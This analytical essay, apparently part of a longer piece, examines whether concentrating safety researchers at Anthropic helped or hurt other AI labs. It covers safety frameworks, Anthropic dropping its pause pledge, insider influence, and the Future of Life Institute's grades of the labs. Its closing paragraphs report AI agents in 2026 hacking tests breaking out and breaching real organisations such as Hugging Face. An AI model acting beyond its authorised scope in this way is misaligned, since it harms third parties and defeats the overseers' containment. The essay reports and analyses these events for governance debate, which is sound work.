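The evidence that Anthropic influenced Google is weaker. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", without mentioning Anthropic. The British government had used the term "Responsible Capability Scaling" in guidance for its AI safety summit in autumn 2023. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that Google DeepMind would discuss the framework at another summit, in Seoul, the following week. Google may therefore have been responding mainly to governments. But the British guidance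 came out about a month after Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic may have influenced Google indirectly.

Google DeepMind's framework is close to Anthropic's in design. The company sets "Critical Capability Levels" in four areas (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research), runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one, and then applies a plan to reduce the risk. But its promise was softer than Anthropic's, because Dragan and her co-authors said the plan should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks, whereas Anthropic had said it would pause. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the framework a step in the right direction but said its commitments were less specific and less firm than those of other labs.

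The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disliked the later changes to Anthropic's safety policy, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he credits the policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to develop frameworks, and notes that California and New York then wrote the idea into law. He seems right about the policy's influence on OpenAI, and plausibly right about Google. But the format of Anthropic's policy spread more than its strictest term did.

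### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's original policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, removed this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most ambitious safeguards into the second group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

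Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Its thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
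- **Governments had done little.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead, politicians moved toward promoting competitiveness and growth.
- **One company couldn't meet the highest requirements.** A report by RAND, a research institute, described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model as "currently not possible", and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

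Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. One executive also cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, discusses another justification, that strict commitments create perverse incentives. A company that has to stop when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

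Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. It also promised a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts would review the reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic's models at the time didn't yet require an outside review. These changes let outsiders see the gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, but they don't oblige Anthropic to close it. The rules have kept changing, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.4.

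The revision looks worse given what employees had said about the old policy. One critic wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He said Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, was an exception whose comments to him had been consistent over time. If researchers chose Anthropic partly because they believed it would have to stop, they relied on a promise the company could withdraw on its own.

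Anthropic is harder to blame for the same retreat at other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One of its reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Google DeepMind, said they considered how much risk their models added relative to rivals' models, which could allow one company to lower its safeguards because another's were weak.

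Competition therefore seems a better explanation than Anthropic's bad example. But Anthropic's founders were supposed to be the people most willing to resist competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable alternative.

### What other companies lose

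Every safety researcher who moves to Anthropic leaves one fewer somewhere else, perhaps at a company that needs internal critics more. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind much of the work on AI control, made the best-known argument for staying in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a rushed developer that is incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Ten of its employees are really concerned about catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. They have little power, but they can still collect evidence that a model is dangerous and install safeguards that take so little effort that nobody objects.

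An invented example shows why the first few concerned employees might matter so much. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of getting a particular safeguard adopted. With n of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Chance of adoption | 100 at company A, none at B | 90 at A, 10 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Company B | 0% | 40.1% |

Company A loses almost nothing when ten people move to company B, where they make a large difference. A comment on the post *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, evidently by Shlegeris himself, makes much the same point about Anthropic, where so many people would try to implement reasonable safety measures that one more adds much less. The comment adds that working there might still make sense, especially on research that other companies can use.

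But the answer depends heavily on the 5% figure. If company B's managers block nearly everything and each person's chance is only 0.2%, ten people together have a 2% chance. One participant in the same discussion objected that Shlegeris far overestimates the influence and resources such people would have. Participants also disagreed about how many safety researchers had quit in protest. One guessed only one or two, while another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

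Google's record partly supports both sides. Turner couldn't get any restrictions into the Pentagon agreement, which suggests that concerned staff have little power when a lot of money or political pressure is involved. But Shah's team did get probes into Gemini, and probes are the sort of safeguard Shlegeris has in mind, one that takes few resources. Google also differs greatly from his scenario, since its alignment team had 30 to 50 people in 2024. The concentration probably hurts a lab like xAI more, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. However, many of Anthropic's researchers might not have gone to xAI anyway.

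Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice from the one Shlegeris recommends. He had worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy since 2019, and in November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued with a good deal of uncertainty that this might be his best way to reduce the risks from AI, which he considers substantial. He also supports restraint in developing more capable systems. His reasoning is a fair reply to Shlegeris because it depends on a particular job, and few people anywhere shape how a leading model behaves, even if one more safety researcher at Anthropic may add little.

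Carlsmith also accepted shares in Anthropic. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he recognised that owning them might distort his judgement. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* objected that someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that more training would be unsafe. This is a serious objection to relying on Anthropic's staff as its internal critics. Google's researchers often own Alphabet shares too, but Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so delaying a model would cost them relatively less.

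### One more competitor

Anthropic, which is led by safety researchers, has also added a competitor to the race it was founded to make safer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. The model wrote working attacks without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

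Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would have built such models soon anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If the most careful developer stops, they say, a less careful one takes the lead. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others hurry, and nobody has measured that well.

The clearest case of acceleration involves OpenAI. ChatGPT developed from the GPT models that Amodei and Brown helped build there, and its success pushed Google to merge its two labs to catch up. OpenAI would probably still have built large language models without the former Google researchers, but it might have taken longer.

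By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at Google or OpenAI, there would be one fewer company to bring into such an agreement, but the founders might not have had the power to get their employer to join.

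Concentrating safety researchers at one company also makes that company's errors more harmful. If Anthropic misjudges a risk, many of the people best able to notice the mistake may miss it, because they read the same internal evidence and depend on the same leaders. The new risk reports and outside reviews could partly remedy this, but only if the reviewers see bad news early and can publish it.

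### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI is a good test of whether a concentration of safety researchers lasts, because it has lost several of its leaders in turn. Amodei and Olah joined it from Google, then left with others in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. People still dispute how much of OpenAI's safety capacity went with them. Amodei had overseen several long-term safety teams, Olah had led interpretability, and Christiano left at about the same time, so OpenAI arguably lost most of its safety leadership. But some of Anthropic's founders had mainly built large models, and Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead alignment research. Nobody can settle the dispute without public staff lists from before and after the departures. The loss was probably severe for interpretability and less severe for training on human feedback, which OpenAI continued to develop.

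OpenAI then built up its safety staff again. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups.

In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group it had formed in 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission. This was a much smaller loss to technical research than the end of the Superalignment team, despite the teams' similar names.

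OpenAI still has a substantial safety organisation. It told the Future of Life Institute in a 2026 survey that it had multiple technical safety teams, working on subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, dangerous abilities and signs of scheming. So its research programme has recovered from losses that looked very damaging at the time. The safety teams' authority may be harder to rebuild. Anthropic's founders took their expertise with them when they left OpenAI, and they had no way to bind its managers to safety rules after they had gone. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses risks.

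### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index from July 2026 is the latest independent comparison of the companies' conduct. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards and decided individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

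| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

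Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is widest in governance. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. In risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models, all three leaders received a C+. These results fit the idea that safety-minded founders improve what a company promises and discloses, but offer less support for the idea that they make its testing much better than that of its closest rivals.

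All the companies did badly on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Some reviewers also questioned the methods that safety researchers prefer. One objected to using interpretability as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention." If that is right, a company with many excellent interpretability researchers could still lack adequate protection.

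The index has several weaknesses. The institute can't check most of what companies claim, so a careful but secretive company could score badly. The institute also has strong views. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Not every expert graded every area, and the report gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another for the same score. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much.

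The biggest problem with using the index to judge concentration is that it can't relate grades to staffing. The survey asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research, but only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number ("10+"). Companies with hardly any visible safety staff scored low, which is consistent with such staff making a difference. But staffing may not be the reason, because a company that cares about safety will tend both to hire researchers and to adopt better policies.

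The institute also stopped collecting evidence before the most serious incidents of 2026 became public. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Agents from Google and Meta also reportedly reached real systems without authorisation during tests that year.

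Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety and still let its models out of a test, so staffing alone didn't separate the companies. They can't be ranked by number of incidents either, because a company that tests more, or is more open about its mistakes, will report more incidents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's breaches happened while the companies were measuring how dangerous their models were. Safety staff are the most likely to want such tests, so hiring more of them could lead to more accidents like these unless the company also gets better at isolating the models it tests.
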